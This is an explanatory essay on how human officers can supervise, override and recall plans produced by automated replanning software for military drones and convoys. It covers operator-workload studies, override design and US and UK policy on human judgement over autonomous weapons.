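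*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examines how the pace of replanning affects the human operator. In the simulation, one person supervised a network of different types of unmanned vehicles while algorithms handled the routes and divided up the tasks. The software prompted operators to consider new plans at three different rates. More frequent prompts led to a higher workload and lower overall system performance.

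Poor performance was also associated with a lack of consensus about when to accept the prompts. Resisting the planner's timing may have caused some of the poor performance, since operators working to a different schedule still had to deal with the prompts. But operators who had already fallen behind may have ignored prompts because they had no time for them, and the association alone can't show which came first.

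A later experiment, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, let operators change how often they received replan alerts during the mission. They started at one of three rates. Most changed the rate, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of where they had started. A single fixed rate is therefore likely to suit some operators badly.

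This supports an adjustable rate, but within limits, because the transparency experiments showed that people don't always choose what helps them. If a sighting can support a route for only seven and a half minutes, an operator shouldn't be able to set the prompts fifteen minutes apart unless something else will alert them. Besides prompting at set intervals, the software can prompt when the current route stops matching what the operator wanted, such as a quiet approach.

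The review workload also grows with the number of vehicles. Operators in the 2025 experiment with an advising agent estimated that they could manage 7.5 drones each. If seven drones each propose a change every four minutes, the operator receives 105 notices an hour, but a reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each can check only 40. An operator who can manage seven drones may therefore be unable to review all their plans.

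### Ways to overrule the planner

Accepting and rejecting are too limited for most disagreements. An officer may like most of a plan, or may want the planner to leave one task alone for the rest of the mission. The main overrides are:

| Override | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one change | Don't photograph B first | The same proposal comes back |
| Lock a task | This drone must photograph A | The lock stays after its reason has gone |
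| Add a constraint | Stay south of the river until 10:30 | No plan may satisfy every constraint |
| Restore an earlier plan | Go back to the 09:45 plan | The vehicles may no longer be able to carry it out |
| Freeze replanning | Accept no new plans for ten minutes | The plan can't respond to real changes |
| Stop the mission | Bring every drone home | Stopping may be dangerous where the vehicles are |

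Locks and constraints can build up until no plan satisfies them all. For example, an officer might lock both photographs, forbid the northern route and require the drone to land by 10:30. If no plan can meet all of these requirements, the software should identify which ones conflict and ask the officer to relax one. If it silently drops the least important one, the officer will believe that a restriction still applies when it doesn't.

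A freeze carries more risk than the frozen window because it lasts longer. A ten-minute freeze also outlasts the drone's safety margin, so the prepared emergency responses must stay available.

Staff have to decide in advance what "stop" means for each vehicle and place, because stopping can be dangerous. A drone that hovers uses up its battery, and a convoy that halts on a bridge is an easy target.

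### Why rejected proposals return

If an officer rejects a change but the data, goals and limits stay the same, the planner will probably propose it again on its next run. In the river example, the officer rejects the flight to B because the scout made his sighting at 09:10, not at 09:50 as recorded. Unless someone corrects the record, the planner will keep using the wrong time and ranking B first.

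The rejection therefore has to change something the planner uses. Forbidding only that exact plan achieves little, because the planner can move one waypoint by 100 m and produce a new plan. A rule against visiting B first would work, but it would also block the change after a reliable report had placed the vehicle at A.

The software should record why the officer rejected a plan. If the data are wrong, it should correct the record. If the danger is too great, it can add a constraint, and if the timing is bad, it can hold the proposal until later. A short list of reasons on the rejection screen would take a few seconds to use and could save the officer from rejecting the same plan repeatedly.

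Sometimes the officer disagrees with the planner's priorities. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out that a planner's objective function, the score it is built to maximise, typically covers only the factors its designers identified at the start, with fixed weights. Their approach lets the operator guide that function, so an officer who keeps rejecting plans that disrupt the convoy could increase the penalty for disruption.

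A new weight affects every later decision, so the software should show its consequences before it takes effect. In the earlier change notice, disrupting the convoy carried a 10-point penalty, and the scout's sighting supported the change until the sighting was about 31 minutes old. Raising the penalty to 20 points shortens that limit to about 21 minutes.

### When an override should end

The information behind an override goes out of date like any other. Suppose an officer bans the northern route at 09:00 because of the air-defence vehicle, which leaves the area at noon. If nobody lifts the ban, the next shift's drones will still take the slower southern route, perhaps without anyone knowing why.

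Each override should therefore include its reason, its author and a condition for ending it. The ban could end when two independent sources report that the vehicle has left. A lock on a photograph could end when the photograph arrives.

A fixed expiry time is simpler, but it can be dangerous when the override is a safety restriction. If the ban ends automatically at 10:00, the planner may send a drone north at 10:00:30 while the vehicle is still there. The software should prompt someone to renew or lift these restrictions and keep them in force until someone responds. Overrides made for convenience can expire automatically after a warning.

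### Why an old plan may no longer work

Restoring an earlier mission plan brings back the instructions, but not the drone's earlier position or the battery charge it has used since.

Suppose that at 09:50 the drone has 45 minutes of battery, of which it must keep five in reserve. The old plan needs 38 minutes of flight, leaving two to spare. The officer approves a change, and the drone turns directly away from bridge A. Each minute flown in the new direction takes another minute to fly back, so the two spare minutes are used up after one minute. If the officer tries to restore the old plan at 09:54, the drone is six minutes short.

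Other changes are just as hard to reverse. Another drone may have taken the charging pad, the convoy may have crossed the river, someone may have fired a weapon, or the sightings used to judge the old route safe may be out of date.

The restore command should therefore make the planner start from the present situation and find the workable plan closest to the old one. The methods for minimising plan distance can do this. The resulting plan goes through the same checks as any other change, because a plan approved at 09:45 may not be safe at 09:54. Change notices can also include the last time the old plan will still be possible, in this case 09:51.

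### Recalling orders already sent

Cancelling a plan at headquarters doesn't cancel the orders based on it. The system must keep a list of everyone who received each order, including anyone a subordinate passed it to, and send the recall to all of them.

If a recall has an independent 90 per cent chance of reaching each of three convoy vehicles, it reaches all three only about 73 per cent of the time. Otherwise, some vehicles may follow the old plan while others follow the new one, which could be worse than all three following either plan.

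Acknowledgements show headquarters which vehicles have received the recall, but they can get lost too. No fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The order therefore needs a default in case no further message arrives. A vehicle told to "start at 10:05 unless recalled" will start if the recall is lost, while one told to "start at 10:05 only if confirmed" will keep to its old plan if the confirmation is lost. Staff should choose the wording that would do less harm if the message were lost.

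Numbering each version of an order lets the vehicle recognise and ignore an old one, such as version 7 arriving after version 8. Recalls also need signatures and sequence numbers, or an enemy could forge one or retransmit one from an earlier mission.

### The rules on human judgement

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every change of plan.

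The directive's categories resemble the approval modes, although they apply to attacks rather than routes. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is close to approval by consent. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is close to approval by exception. Other autonomous weapons need no further input after activation.

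The requirement that comes closest to granting authority in advance concerns time and place. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A replanner that sends an armed drone into a new area could therefore need an operator's input first, and if jamming blocks it, the drone would have to end the engagement.

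Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Certain operator-supervised defensive systems and some non-lethal systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Much mission replanning falls outside these rules. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover the drone that photographs the bridges. It may also exclude planning software that doesn't fire weapons itself. CSIS argues that software which chooses targets and directs weapons should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right, because the decision to strike is made there.

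The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't explain its main standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment." Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. A flexible standard can suit very different weapons, but it gives a designer no minimum review time and no maximum number of changes per reviewer.

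In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version of the text as the latest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. Just Security recommends using the update to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems.

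The memorandum also says AI systems must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their results and correct them. Some projects may struggle with monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

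Britain's Ministry of Defence said in its 2022 AI policy that weapons must not identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy does not require a person to approve each action. The ministry gave the example of hypersonic missiles attacking a ship, whose defences may have to fire faster than anyone could react. Like the American standard, the policy lets commanders exercise judgement partly by setting limits in advance.

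Drone strikes in the Ukraine war still involve many people. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission has a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensors, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. One small drone can require three to six people. CSIS sees software as the only way to reduce that number. Reducing it would also leave fewer people to notice a bad plan.

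### Approval at machine speed

Human approval can become a formality. According to War on the Rocks, researchers Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita found that a human in the loop provides little protection when the interface encourages people to defer to the machine. The reviewer may also take the blame for an error that nobody could have found in the time available.

Waiting for approval can cause the mission to fail. While an officer takes two minutes to approve a turn, a drone flying at 60 km/h travels 2 km, possibly towards the threat it needs to avoid.

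A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between catching harmful changes and delaying good ones. Suppose 12 of the planner's 120 hourly changes are harmful, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of harmful changes when spending 90 seconds on each change, but only 20 per cent when spending 30 seconds. Under approval by consent, careful review covers 40 changes an hour and lets through 1.6 harmful ones on average, but holds up 72 good ones. Skimming all 120 holds up no good changes but lets through 9.6 harmful ones. Careful review is clearly better if the good changes mostly save a minute or two, but if many of them move vehicles out of danger, the delays could do more damage than the errors.

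The Pentagon has recently given more weight to the risk of delay. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on getting counter-drone systems to troops faster, Hegseth told commanders to weigh that risk alongside the risk of using a system, and required a signed explanation for any rejected request (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

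That memorandum concerns the approval of equipment, and the department said it didn't change the rules for operational use. But if plan reviews also required a written explanation for each rejection, while accepting a plan took one click, a busy officer would accept more plans. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would remove this bias but make reviews longer.

### Keeping people who can plan without the software

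Reviewers need enough experience to see what is wrong with a plan, and they usually get it by making plans themselves. War on the Rocks argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information but largely preserve the part that coordinates and answers for it. Job cuts should fall mainly on people who collect data and assemble briefings, and least on those with the expertise to challenge the results.

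A smaller headquarters needs less equipment, moves more easily and sends out fewer signals for an enemy to detect. But spare people also help a headquarters survive, because a very small staff may have nobody who can take over if a section chief becomes unavailable during a crisis or the network fails. The commentary therefore proposes testing alternative arrangements at one headquarters first.

Such a test should include periods without the software. In DASH-3, people took about 19 minutes to write a plan, or roughly three an hour, so a staff working by hand can't keep up with a planner that issues 120 changes. The staff would need to run fewer missions, with simpler plans and wider safety margins. Regular practice would show how many missions they can handle, and commanders need that number before they decide to switch the planner off.
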